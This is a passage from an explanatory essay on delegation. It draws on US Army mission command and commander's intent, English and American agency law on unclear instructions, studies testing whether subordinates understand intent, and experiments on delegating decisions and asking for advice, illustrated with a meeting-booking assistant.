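| Outcomes to avoid | Paying for rooms that nobody uses |
| Constraints | The budget, and step-free access |

The Army's version of intent covers the purpose, the key tasks and the desired end state. Klein's list adds the reasons for the plan, the decisions to expect and the outcomes to avoid, which are especially useful when circumstances change. If the speaker cancels, an assistant who knows only the steps will keep looking at the third week, without realizing that the reason for choosing it is gone and the other weeks are open again.

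In *The Standard Operations Order Format*, Filiberti proposed that the Army's standard order open with the intent, before the mission and the situation. It would also have a separate paragraph on possible contingencies, so that commanders would have to think some of them through.

Commanders have differed in how much they write when stating their intent. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, reports that Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words and often had contents that did not follow doctrine. Holder also describes an experiment in which stating priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost, worked better than prescribing a course of action. Soldiers readily understand such priorities, such as whether to keep contact with the enemy or rescue a comrade when the rescue would endanger others.

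### When to depart from an order

The U.S. Army describes disciplined initiative as a subordinate's duty to use initiative within the commander's intent to achieve the desired end state. "Disciplined" means subordinates follow the order and the plan until they realise these no longer suit the situation. This can happen when the enemy does something unexpected, a worse threat appears, or an opportunity offers a better chance of success than the original plan.

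Before acting, the subordinate should consider at least whether the action will further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. Suppose the captain knows of a second bridge two kilometres away, on B Company's side of the railway. Taking it would serve the intent, because the fuel could still arrive by noon. But B Company isn't expecting anyone there and might open fire, so the captain should warn it first. Attacking an ammunition store in the opposite direction, even an undefended one, would not serve the intent, because it would leave the fuel column stranded.

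Whether a subordinate should ask first depends mainly on urgency. If there is time, the subordinate should tell the commander what has changed and recommend a course of action, so that the commander can consider the effect on other units and arrange support. If the subordinate can't reach the commander, or would lose an opportunity by waiting, the subordinate must depart from the order. The Army chose the word "must" to require initiative in these circumstances, not merely permit it. The subordinate then reports the new situation as soon as possible.

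The manual also tells a subordinate who is unsure whether to call the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity to act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent. In terms of the expected-cost rule, the Army assumes that in battle the delay from asking usually does more harm than the error it might prevent. The Army's 1941 field manual stated more bluntly that inaction would draw more severe censure than an error of judgment. German doctrine also treated inaction as the worse fault. An assistant booking a hotel for May has much less reason to act when unsure, because waiting a few hours rarely means losing the booking.

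The condition about intent also makes the rule less safe than it looks, because a captain who has misunderstood the intent will still feel sure of acting within it. The overconfident assistant in the expected-cost example likewise saw no reason to ask.

For ordinary situations, the Army recommends that subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses. This falls between the third and fourth degrees of initiative on Oncken and Wass's scale, because the subordinate reports before acting, as when making a recommendation, but does not wait for approval. The commander has to reply only to object. Like the fourth degree, this approach suits actions that the commander can still stop or reverse.

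The Army illustrates initiative with the paratroopers who landed in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communications and set up roadblocks. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. However, the paratroopers had an unusually simple problem, because almost any damage they did behind enemy lines served the commander's purpose.

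A more complex campaign, in the Sinai in 1956, went less smoothly. Moshe Dayan, who commanded the Israeli army, gave brigade commanders a target and a direction and told them not to ask for more troops. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed heavy reliance on improvisation and a lack of strong control. The Army's question about throwing the operation out of step addresses this danger, but brigade commanders can answer it only if they know what the neighbouring brigades are doing.

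Subordinates also need to believe that their commander will back them. The manual tells commanders to accept good-faith mistakes in training so that subordinates gain confidence before combat. Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels writing in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argued that new doctrine alone would not produce this support. They analysed 52 student research projects on mission command and identified distrust and fear of risk as the main obstacles, especially on home bases. When something went wrong, the Army tended to write a checklist and require approval from the whole chain of command. Soldiers even had to complete a risk worksheet before travelling for leisure. Orsi and Mundell did not measure how often leaders interfered, but their account is a good reason not to infer how an army behaves from its manuals.

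### Asking before the work starts

Armies reduce the need for questions in the field by having subordinates raise them beforehand. In US practice, subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief immediately after receiving an order. They explain in their own words the commander's intent, their own tasks, and how these relate to other units' tasks. If A Company's captain thinks the bridge is for infantry, the commander can correct this in a sentence.

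Subordinates give the backbrief after the confirmation brief, once they have made a plan. They explain to the commander how they intend to carry out the order. A captain can understand the order and still plan to cross the railway in front of B Company's guns. The confirmation brief would probably not reveal that mistake, because the captain would not yet have worked out a route.

An exchange of letters from the American Civil War worked much like a backbrief. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked for a plan of operations as early as possible. Sherman restated the aim in his reply and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant could judge from that addition whether Sherman understood how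 his campaign fitted with the other two.

These briefings take a commander's time when a delay does little harm, and they can make an urgent call unnecessary later. They cannot cover an event nobody foresees. For events they can foresee, commanders list in advance the information they need for their own decisions. US doctrine calls these items commander's critical information requirements. They cover the enemy and the surroundings, such as whether tanks have reached the river, and the commander's own forces, such as whether the fuel column has less than half its trucks.

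Such a list is a set of escalation triggers, similar to those hospitals use for calling senior doctors. With it, the subordinate no longer has to judge whether the commander would want to know something. In the meeting booking example, the manager could ask to be told at once if attendance falls below 15 or a hotel demands a non-refundable payment. A long list would bring back the overload that delegation was meant to relieve, so each item should bear on a decision the manager might change.

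Holder cites a related argument that "if X happens, do Y" rules let army teams coordinate without talking, because each member knows what to do and what the others will do when X happens. Unlike a reporting requirement, such a rule settles the action in advance, so the decision doesn't go back to the commander.

### Unclear instructions in the law of agency

Agency law governs people who can make contracts or otherwise change a principal's legal position, such as brokers and company buyers. Disputes over unclear instructions usually reach court after someone has lost money, and the judge must decide who pays. Few cases concern agents who asked too many questions, because a client who tires of the questions can find another agent. The case law therefore mainly covers judges' views of agents who asked too few.

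The leading English case is *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). An English merchant asked agents in Mauritius to buy 500 tons of sugar within a price limit, adding that 50 tons more or less would not matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons within the limit, and shipped it. The merchant refused the sugar, arguing that he had ordered a single cargo of roughly 500 tons.

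The House of Lords decided for the agents. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order has two possible meanings and the agent acts on one of them in good faith, the principal can't disown the act by claiming to have meant the other. The rule puts the loss on the person who could most easily have prevented it. The merchant could have made the order clear by adding a sentence, while the agents would have had to wait weeks for a reply by sea as the price moved.

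*European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983) concerned a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted the earlier rule but held that agents who rely on their own reading must act reasonably in doing so. If the ambiguity is obvious from the document and there is time, an agent may well have to ask the principal before acting, especially since modern communications make asking quick. A reasonable reading is therefore no longer always enough, because the court may also consider whether it was reasonable to act on any reading without checking.

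Suppose the manager writes "book the usual place". An assistant who knows of two usual places can see the ambiguity and should ask. But if the company has used only one hotel since the assistant joined, and the manager means an older favourite, the assistant would have no reason to ask. Under the reasoning in the two cases, the company would have to bear the cost of the mistake.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises US agency law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote it, and courts often follow it although they don't have to. Agents have actual authority to act when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated to them, that the principal wants them to do so. The belief must be reasonable when the agent acts, so the principal can't undo the authority by changing their mind afterwards. Whether it is reasonable depends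 on the principal's objectives as well as the literal instructions.

Two rules limit the agent's freedom to interpret instructions. If the agent knows what the principal means, no other reading is reasonable, even if it fits the words more naturally. An assistant who knows that the manager uses "central" to mean near the office can't take it to mean in the city centre. The agent must also interpret instructions in light of the duty of loyalty, so the assistant can't choose a reading because it leads to a hotel that gives the assistant reward points.

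The Restatement also requires agents to make a reasonable effort to volunteer facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's work, unless this would breach a superior duty to someone else. An assistant who hears that eight of the 20 people will be abroad in May should therefore tell the manager, even if the instructions are clear and the assistant has no questions.

Courts give agents much less freedom when an instruction is clear. In *Fray v Voules* (1859), an attorney settled a case against the client's express instructions. The court held that the attorney was liable even if the settlement was reasonable and made in good faith. An agent who thinks a clear instruction is foolish can argue against it or resign, but generally may not replace it with a better one.

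### Emergencies and approval after the fact

The main exception is agency of necessity, which lets agents bind a principal in an emergency without having been given authority. They must be unable to get instructions in time, act in good faith for the principal's benefit, and do only what the emergency reasonably requires.

English courts have applied these conditions strictly. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a load of Jersey tomatoes at Weymouth, and the railway sold them locally because they were going bad. The railway lost because it could have contacted the owner first. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), London agents sold furs they were holding for a buyer in Romania, whom they could not reach during the German occupation. They also lost, because the furs would have kept in storage and there was no need to sell them. The judge also found that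 the agents had not acted in good faith.

A principal who can be reached may still fail to reply. In *The Winson*, a 1981 House of Lords case, salvors took wheat off a stranded ship and brought it to Manila. They asked the wheat's owner for instructions, received none, and stored it under cover. The Lords held that the owner had to pay for the storage because the salvors had a duty to look after the goods in their hands. Storing the wheat was cautious because it left the owner free to decide later what to do with it.

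An agent without authority can also act first and hope for approval. If the principal accepts the transaction, which lawyers call ratification, the law generally treats it as authorized from the start. The principal must know the important facts, so an assistant who hides the cancellation terms of a hotel booking can't count on the manager's approval. Until the principal ratifies, the agent carries the risk. If the manager refuses, the company may still owe the hotel money if the company had led the hotel to believe that the assistant could book. The company may then claim its loss from the assistant.

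### Where the two sets of rules differ

Military doctrine and agency law both give great weight to time and to whether the delegate can reach the principal. They differ most when the instruction is clear but circumstances have changed.

| Situation | US Army | Agency law |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction, principal reachable in time | Clarify it, ideally at the briefing | Ask if the ambiguity is obvious |
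| Unclear instruction, principal unreachable | Act within the intent | Act on a reasonable reading in good faith |
| Clear instruction that no longer fits, principal reachable in time | Report and recommend a change | Report and get new instructions |
| Clear instruction that no longer fits, principal unreachable | Depart from it, within the intent | Generally follow it, with a narrow exception for emergencies |
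| Afterwards | Report as soon as possible | Tell the principal the important facts |

Military doctrine lets a soldier depart from an order either to avoid a loss or to seize an opportunity. Agency of necessity protects an agent who departs from instructions to prevent harm, but not one who breaks clear instructions to take a bargain. One likely reason for the difference is that a commercial principal can usually tolerate missing a bargain, while an army that misses an opening may face a stronger enemy the next day. A commander also has more reason to trust soldiers' judgment of what counts as an opportunity, because they share training and a written statement of the commander's intent, while a company buyer may have only a price limit and a delivery date.

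Agency law and military doctrine also distribute losses differently. In agency law, the principal generally bears the cost of an agent's reasonable misreading but can recover from an agent who exceeded their authority, so agents can often work out their liability before they act. In the U.S. Army, subordinates are accountable to their commander for how they use delegated authority, while the commander remains solely responsible for what they do. A captain who takes the wrong bridge doesn't have to pay for it, but the commander largely determines whether the mistake damages the captain's career.

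A commander who delegates a decision can't delegate legal responsibility for it either. After the Second World War, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general, for failing to control troops who committed atrocities. An Australian inquiry led by Paul Brereton was more lenient toward officers whose special forces had allegedly killed people unlawfully in Afghanistan. It found no evidence that commanders at troop level or above knew of the crimes or were recklessly indifferent to them, and no failure to take reasonable steps. It added that few people would have suspected elite soldiers of such conduct, and that detailed supervision was inconsistent with mission command.

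White objects to that last argument. A commander need not watch every action, but must have supervision and reporting systems that can detect wrongdoing, and must act on warning signs. On White's reading, a commander who lets subordinates act without permission must work harder to learn what they did.

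## Tests of whether subordinates understand a commander's intent

Subordinates who depart from an order can act on the commander's intent only if they have understood it. Commanders state their intent before the fighting, and subordinates hardly need it while the plan works, so a misunderstanding can go unnoticed until the plan fails. A few researchers have tested for such misunderstandings by giving subordinates a written scenario in which the plan fails, then comparing their responses with what the commander wanted.

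### Four battalions and two surprises

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, ran the main test of this kind in the 1990s, with four American battalions and four company commanders from each. *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes the method. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They thought they were practising writing orders and didn't know the research was about intent.

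Each battalion then got two unexpected situations. In one, a company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck and Woods considered the stated intent a sufficient guide in both. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do. The company commanders thought aloud on video while choosing a response, and the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched their own.

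The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. Shattuck and Woods thought six of the 17 should not count. In three, the company commanders had stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because they had misread the information they were given. In the other three, they had chosen something substantially different from the battalion commander's answer, which the battalion commander accepted because their reasoning was broadly right. Without these six, 11 of the 32 responses matched, or 34%.

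The stricter count rightly excludes the misreadings, because a captain who stays put by mistake has been lucky, and the same mistake could lose the company next time. The case for excluding the other three is weaker, because mission command is supposed to let subordinates reach the commander's goal by their own method. Counting those three as successes gives 14 of 32, or 44%. Some of the 15 rejected responses may also have served the intent in another way, since the battalion commanders compared them with a particular action they had in mind.

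A backbrief is an incomplete test of whether a captain understands the commander's intent. It lets the commander check the captain's plan, but shows little about what the captain would do if the plan failed.

### What the better company commanders did

Company commanders who matched the battalion commander's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. The others generally didn't mention the battalion commander's intent.

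In one poor response, a company commander wanted to move the company without enough time to finish, so the enemy would have caught it in the flank. Others had information about enemy units but didn't use it. Some stuck to their assigned mission when a major event nearby threatened the battalion's purpose. A few refused to act until they knew more, although the battalion commanders expected a decision in these situations. Whether such a refusal counts as asking too much depends on how soon an answer could arrive.

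In some cases, a battalion commander and a company commander disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant. Questions from subordinates are unlikely to fix this, because a company commander who is sure what "delay" means has no reason to ask. The battalion commander has to find the difference, for example by asking the company commander to describe what the company would do.

Civilians also follow procedures too rigidly. Shattuck and Woods cite 1987 research on nuclear power plants, which found that some operators kept following rules after circumstances had changed, while others improvised without knowing enough to do it well. Another 1987 study examined technicians working with an expert system and found that the correct way to solve a problem departed from the prescribed steps in 78% of cases.

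Sixteen company commanders are too few for precise conclusions. If their 32 responses were independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 52%. The actual uncertainty is larger because the responses were not independent, as each commander gave two and each battalion gave eight. The study also does not show that rereading the intent caused the better decisions, since more capable officers may be more likely to reread it.

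The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not clearly do better. But with 16 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before researchers can readily tell it from chance, so time together might help a good deal without showing a clear effect in this study.

### Larger tests with simpler questions

Andrew Leggatt tested more than 100 people during a multinational exercise whose headquarters was spread over several countries. Participants read short statements and marked each one as a true or false account of the commander's intent. The commander, an American major-general, had helped write them. Participants were right about 70% of the time, a modest score given that guessing would get about half right.

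Teams closer to the commander in the organization scored higher, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. They seem to have known more about what the commander did not want, an item on Klein's list that orders often leave out. Participants in countries where English was not the main language scored lower but were just as confident. They may have misunderstood the intent, the test statements or both.

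When American and Singaporean researchers used a similar test, teams with basic command tools recognised the intent better than teams with more advanced ones. In an Australian exercise in 2000, Peter Murphy asked commanders and their subordinates to rank possible reactions to an event. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with each other but disagreed with their commander. So when a subordinate checks an interpretation with colleagues, they may agree with it even though it is wrong.

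### Written orders and spoken answers

Commanders often make their intent harder to find by writing too much. Most of the statements Klein collected were between 76 and 200 words long. Dotterer reported in *Commander's Intent* that company commanders in training often gave lengthy guidance under the heading of intent, which made it harder to tell the intent from the plan.

Shattuck and Woods found the same fault in the battalions they studied, where the part of the statement on method was often very specific. It set out a path from the start of the operation to the end, which is no help once something unexpected blocks it.

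A brigade commander at the US Army's National Training Center was proud of his clear statements of intent. One statement named the hill that one unit would secure, the enemy force another would pin down, and the route along which artillery and aircraft would push the enemy. In a later briefing, a battalion commander asked him to clarify that battalion's mission. The brigade commander replied, with some irritation, that if the battalion failed, another task force would not get through. This reply explained why the task mattered, so it would still be useful if the details of the plan changed. The written statement had taken far more work and was arguably less clear. The brigade commander gave the better explanation only when asked, and he evidently thought he had already answered the question.

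Commanders can also check whether subordinates understand their intent before anything goes wrong, by discussing hypothetical situations with them. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) describes a folding card that guides company commanders through such a conversation. The commander invents a situation, changes it with a "what if" question, and asks subordinates what they would do and why. They then discuss whether the answer fits the commander's intent. While developing the card, the researchers noticed that commanders tended to ask one "what if" question after another without exploring the reasons behind the answers, so they included an instruction to take one question at a time.

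In a field trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, using the card for two hours made leaders and subordinates agree more closely about intent. Agreement in a discussion does not guarantee a good decision in combat, but the method addresses what a backbrief misses. A manager could do the same with an assistant booking a meeting by asking, "What would you do if the speaker cancelled?"

### What officers say about their own armies

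Nilsson (2021), in *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context*, surveyed 39 of the 44 students on a staff course at the Swedish Defence University. The respondents were captains and majors whom the Army had chosen for promotion, so they don't represent all its officers. They rated from 1 to 5 how far mission command was practised in various units and activities.

| Setting | Average rating |
|---|---|
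| Ranger units | 4.10 |
| Doctrine and handbooks | 3.95 |
| Manoeuvre units | 3.49 |
| Their own workplace | 3.27 |
| Artillery | 2.34 |
| Air defence | 2.28 |
| Administrative work | 1.57 |

Artillery and air defence may have received low ratings because their work needs tight coordination. The rating for administration matters because administrative work takes up so much of an officer's time. Some respondents thought they could switch easily between regulated office work and freer command in the field, but others said the office habits carried over into exercises.

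The officers mostly said they did not mind subordinates solving a task differently than they would have (4.24 out of 5). They also tended to agree that commanders commonly exercise detailed control (3.57) and that how much freedom subordinates get depends on the commander's personal need for control (4.22). This group may have been unusually tolerant, or officers may notice control from above more readily than the control they exercise themselves. We can't tell which from a survey of only one side.

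The officers tended to think that failure harmed promotion and access to training (3.41), and they doubted that their workplaces tolerated it (2.89). This gives them a personal reason to ask permission even when the answer adds nothing, because a superior who approves a decision shares the blame if it fails.

Nilsson (2020) interviewed Swedish Army officers and named shared understanding, trust and tolerance of failure among the conditions for mission command. The officers considered the usual two-year posting too short for a commander to build the relationship with a unit that mission command requires. All the company commanders in Shattuck's simulation had served for less than two years, so the simulation could not have shown a benefit that takes longer to appear.

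In NATO, commanders also lead people trained by other armies. The alliance made mission command its overarching command philosophy in 2022. *Multinational Mission Command* (Sjøgren and Nilsson, 2025) reports interviews with 33 senior NATO leaders, which revealed a gap between the doctrine and its use. NATO commanders lacked some of the means national armies have to put a command philosophy into practice. Sjøgren and Nilsson recommended that commanders get people to read and discuss the doctrine, arrange training that allows sensible risks, and use simple language. Leggatt's results from non-English-speaking countries support the advice about language, but neither the interviews nor the Swedish survey tested whether anyone understood a particular order.

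### What the war in Ukraine can show

Many accounts of Russia's 2022 invasion credit Ukraine's early success to junior commanders who acted on their own initiative. Small Wars Journal's *What National Culture Teaches Us About Mission Command* attributed heavy Russian casualties in several places to commanders who kept following orders to bypass Ukrainian strongpoints. Fortune (2022) reported that people close to the Russian defence ministry recognised that Ukraine's more devolved command was efficient. They had little reason to praise the enemy, which makes their view somewhat more credible.

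*Decentralized decision-making in small units* (2025), a Ukrainian paper, describes how platoon commanders cut off from the main force chose their own positions and manoeuvres and arranged cooperation with neighbouring units. It attributes success to their training, trust between levels of command, clear standard procedures and a continuous exchange of information. *Enhancing Decision-Making Resilience through Mission Command* (Tudorache and Constantinescu, 2024) bases its conclusions about both armies on a literature review and indirect observation. Such work can show how delegation might help, but not how much it contributed to the result, because Ukrainian troops also had strong motivation, foreign intelligence and the advantages of defending their own country.

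Delegation was also far from universal on the Ukrainian side. Nine Ukrainian commanders, from company to brigade level, told the Kyiv Independent of systematic false reporting, blame-shifting, and a habit of putting positions before lives. Euromaidan Press' *The Soviet disease plaguing both armies* attributed the fall of two cities in late 2025 to commanders who lied about holding them. In December that year, the chief sergeant of Ukraine's armed forces, Oleksandr Kosynskyi, said in ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (2025) that a commander need only make clear what result is required, when and why. His statement is evidence of official policy, but the nine commanders' complaints give reason to doubt that it describes ordinary practice.

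Nine interviews are too few to show how common false reporting was. But a commander who lets subordinates act first and report later depends on those reports. If subordinates expect punishment for bad news, the commander may continue with a failed plan without knowing that a decision is needed.

### The dispute over decentralised command

Miller, in *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, summarises the political scientist Stephen Biddle's historical case for decentralisation. As firepower grew deadlier in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, armies had to spread out to survive. Commanders could no longer see most of their soldiers or reach them by voice, so people who knew what was happening nearby had to make the decisions.

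Critics argue that this reason has weakened because satellites and helmet cameras can show a distant commander much of what a subordinate sees. They also object to how doctrine presents the choice. Miller reports that Amos Fox thought the US Army should have been offering commanders options rather than prescribing mission command. Andrew Hill and Heath Niemi complained that the Army assumes decentralised control from the start, instead of treating it as one possible answer to how much control to exercise.

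Their strongest argument concerns coordination, which failed among Dayan's brigades in the Sinai in 1956. The brigades had orders to keep signalling their advances, but Dayan had almost no way to influence the battle. Israel still captured most of the peninsula in about a week, so the brigades' independence did harm but was hardly ruinous. The brigades also needed contact with each other, which reports to Dayan could not replace. The better company commanders in Shattuck's simulation recognised this need, and economic models suggest that such contact can work when local commanders share enough of the same aims.

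Recent fighting in Ukraine makes the timing of an attack more important. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, studied unusually successful Ukrainian units and did not set out to describe how most units fight. As Miller recounts, their attacks follow a sequence. Drones survey a sector, then drones and artillery isolate it. Other weapons then wear down the defenders and pin them in place before tanks and infantry close in. A subordinate who attacked before the earlier steps were complete would lose the force. A commander therefore has good reason to control when the assault begins, but can still let the company decide how to cross the last field.

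Miller thinks coastal warfare will need even more central control, because ground troops there must work with ships, aircraft, satellites and cyber units. Few of these can usefully be placed under a junior commander, and a single decision can lose a billion-dollar warship.

Both sides claim that their approach is faster. Supporters of mission command say subordinates lose time by asking for orders, and the Swedish officers mostly agreed that mission command speeds up decisions. Miller cites organizational research by Chanuwas Aswamenakul, Paul Smaldino and Tyler Marghetis to argue for centralising when speed matters most. The two claims may apply to different situations. A captain who is the first to see a gap in the enemy's line wastes time by asking headquarters. But if headquarters learns that a cyberattack has briefly blinded the enemy's radar, it can probably get several units moving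 sooner by giving orders than by waiting for them to agree among themselves.

Miller accepts that technology won't remove the need for local decisions. An enemy can jam or falsify communications, and using a radio can give away a unit's position. A commander who receives every camera feed still can't pay attention to all of them. In the jungle, trees hide soldiers from the drones meant to keep headquarters informed. The Swedish officers thought mission command would matter more against a technologically superior enemy (4.30 out of 5). An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute adds that, even with drones and networks, it is still hard for frightened, exhausted soldiers with incomplete information to turn a commander's intent into action.

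Miller concludes that armies should train for both centralised and decentralised command and be able to switch between them. Subordinates would then have to know which one applied, even after losing contact with headquarters. A captain who wrongly believed headquarters was still directing the attack might wait for an order that never came, so the commander would need to say in advance when control passes to the captain.

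## Laboratory experiments on handing over decisions and asking for help

The Swedish officers thought a commander's personal need for control affected how much freedom subordinates got, but a survey can't show whether such commanders have good reasons for keeping control. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the payments so that principals lose money by keeping a decision, and count how many still keep it. Pairing strangers for a short task also removes most other motives, such as pleasing a colleague or protecting a reputation.

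### Keeping control at a loss

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model, in which people must work to find out which project is best. A principal first decides whether to keep the right to choose the project or give it to a subordinate. Principals often kept the right even when they would have earned more by giving it up. Whoever held the right tended to put in more effort than was worthwhile, and a large percentage of subordinates put in less than would have earned them the most money.

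Many of these subordinates cut their effort by more than the risk of being overruled would justify in Aghion and Tirole's model. A manager who keeps the final say may therefore get less initiative from subordinates than the model predicts.

Principals might keep control because they misjudge the odds or because they like being in charge. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, isolated the second reason. They first found the terms on which a principal was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Each option amounts to a gamble over money, so they then had the same principal value the two gambles with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about money would value them equally. In an invented example, an indifferent principal values the gamble from keeping the decision at 90 and the gamble from delegating at 105, so the right to decide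 must be worth 15 to that person. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide for its own sake.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports similar experiments in France and Japan, designed to distinguish between the wishes for power, self-reliance, and independence from others. Participants in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive. This makes over-asking harder to define, because a manager who enjoys choosing the hotel may be glad of a question even if the answer doesn't improve the booking.

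### Delegating or listening to a report

Managers don't always lose money by keeping control. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested their three-project model on 466 participants in Amsterdam. In the one situation where the manager's and worker's interests conflicted, project A paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, project C paid the manager 10 and the worker 120, and project B paid each 80. The chance that their interests agreed was 75%, 60% or 40%, depending on the group.

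In some rounds every manager had to delegate but could first rule out projects. Managers allowed an average of 2.6 projects when the chance of agreement was 75%, 1.9 when it was 60% and 1.7 when it was 40%. They became stricter as agreement became less likely, in line with the optimal strategy in the model. They had reason to be careful, because when interests conflicted and workers had a free choice, they picked the project that was worst for the manager about 75% to 87% of the time.

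Later, managers could choose between delegating and keeping the decision after hearing a message from the worker. They mostly kept it.

| What managers did | 75% chance of agreement | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the decision and heard a message | 63% | 65% | 71% |
| Delegated, allowing all three projects | 29% | 3% | 1% |
| Delegated, allowing two | 7% | 27% | 16% |
| Delegated, allowing one | 1% | 4% | 13% |

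When Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof removed the option to rule out projects, managers kept the decision even more often, in 85% of cases at the 60% level and 94% at the 40% level. Many managers apparently delegate only if they can set limits, such as the spending limit in the meeting example.

Keeping control did not reduce these managers' earnings. In the earlier rounds, they earned significantly more by hearing a message and then deciding than by delegating at the 60% level, and there was no significant difference at the other two levels. Managers who had earned more from delegation in those rounds were also more likely to choose it later, while their questionnaire answers about power and control did not predict their choice. The questionnaire is a cruder measure than the one Bartling and colleagues used, but it gave no sign that a taste for control influenced the managers. Dominguez-Martinez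 and Sloof also describe a 2012 experiment by Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim with two games, one favouring communication and the other delegation. Managers largely chose as theory predicted, although many still refused to delegate in the game that favoured it.

Listening worked fairly well in Amsterdam because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, they disclosed this in only 2% to 12% of cases. Managers often misjudged how far to trust them. At the 75% level, managers who received a message favouring project C would have done best to choose C, but did so only about half the time. At the 40% level, they often followed a message favouring B when A would have paid them more.

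The form of the message made some difference. At the 60% level, workers who could only state facts were truthful in 15.7% of conflicts, compared with 2.5% for those who could only make recommendations. Oncken and Wass wanted subordinates to bring recommendations, which saves the manager time. A manager who suspects a conflict of interest might also ask for the facts behind the recommendation, though most workers in the experiment misreported the facts too.

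In *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, an earlier version with two levels of agreement, Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) concluded that neither workers' dislike of lying nor managers' credulity seemed to explain why the messages were so informative. They now think a modest share of credulous managers may have helped. If a few managers believe whatever they hear, a worker gains by telling the truth whenever interests agree, even if most managers are sceptical.

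Participants met a randomly chosen partner each round, so a worker who lied had little to fear from the same manager later. An assistant who steers a manager towards the wrong hotel has to work with that manager again the following week, which probably makes lying less attractive. The best and worst outcomes in a conflict also differed by only 110 points, or 44 euro cents. As in Dessein's model, the manager had no private information, so the game can't show whether an assistant should ask how much comfort the manager wants.

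### When people resent being given a decision

The principals in these games were free to delegate, and nobody measured whether the delegate wanted the job. A separate series of experiments and surveys, with 2,478 participants in the United States, suggests that delegates often don't want it. The researchers summarised the series in *Research*, an American Association for Physician Leadership article on how to delegate decisions. In each comparison, one person either handed a decision to someone else or asked for advice and kept the responsibility.

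In one study, 181 employees recalled an occasion when someone had asked them either to make a decision or to give advice. Those who recalled being given the decision were less willing to help the same person with another decision. In another study, 195 people chatted online with two candidates for a manager's job and were more likely to hire the one who had asked for advice. In a third, 173 online workers chatted with a teammate and could then stay or switch to someone else. Those whose teammate had handed them a decision were more likely to switch. The last two studies are more persuasive because the participants were reacting to a request they had just received.

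People thought it unfair to be given a decision they saw as the other person's responsibility. The researchers then varied the decision to find out when people felt this way.

| Study | Delegation caused resentment, or seemed less fair | Delegation caused no extra resentment, or seemed fairer |
|---|---|---|
| 578 people imagined a decision about pay or jobs | Layoffs | Bonuses |
| Participants imagined choosing the site of a new bank branch | Their job was employee benefits | Their job was real estate |
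| 981 people imagined setting a work-from-home schedule | The schedule was for the team's administrator | The schedule was their own |

Suppose the venue turns out to hold only 12 people, and the manager tells the assistant to decide which eight of the 20 to leave out. The decision will upset people, affect the assistant's colleagues, and probably fall outside the assistant's job. The researchers would advise the manager to ask the assistant for a suggestion but make the decision. If the manager has to delegate it, they suggest explaining how it falls within the assistant's role or promising to take responsibility for any bad consequences.

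The summary has no effect sizes, so it's hard to tell whether the resentment would outweigh an hour of the manager's time. The experiments also always compared being handed a decision with being asked for advice, which shows respect for the adviser's opinion. People might resent a delegated decision much less if the alternative were to have no say.

Sloof and von Siemens (2021) found a benefit of delegation that could offset some of the resentment. They compared how hard followers worked on the same project depending on who had chosen it and what information was available at the time. Followers put in an efficient amount of effort when they had chosen the project. An assistant who picked the hotel may work harder to make the meeting there run smoothly, provided the assistant didn't see the choice as someone else's responsibility.

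### Whether asking for advice looks incompetent

Delegates may also avoid asking because they fear looking incompetent. In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015) found that this fear is often misplaced. Their five experiments had about 1,500 participants in total, according to Quartz's *Asking for advice at work makes you seem smart, not stupid*.

Florida Tech's *Seek Advice!* describes an experiment in which 170 participants believed they were testing how instant messaging with an anonymous partner affected performance. After they worked on a brainteaser, the partner sent a message either asking for advice or just expressing hope that it had gone well. Participants who were asked for advice rated the partner as more competent and said they would be more likely to go to that partner for advice on a similar task. In Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes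 a Good Impression*, the researchers explained that a request flatters the adviser, who then thinks better of the person asking.

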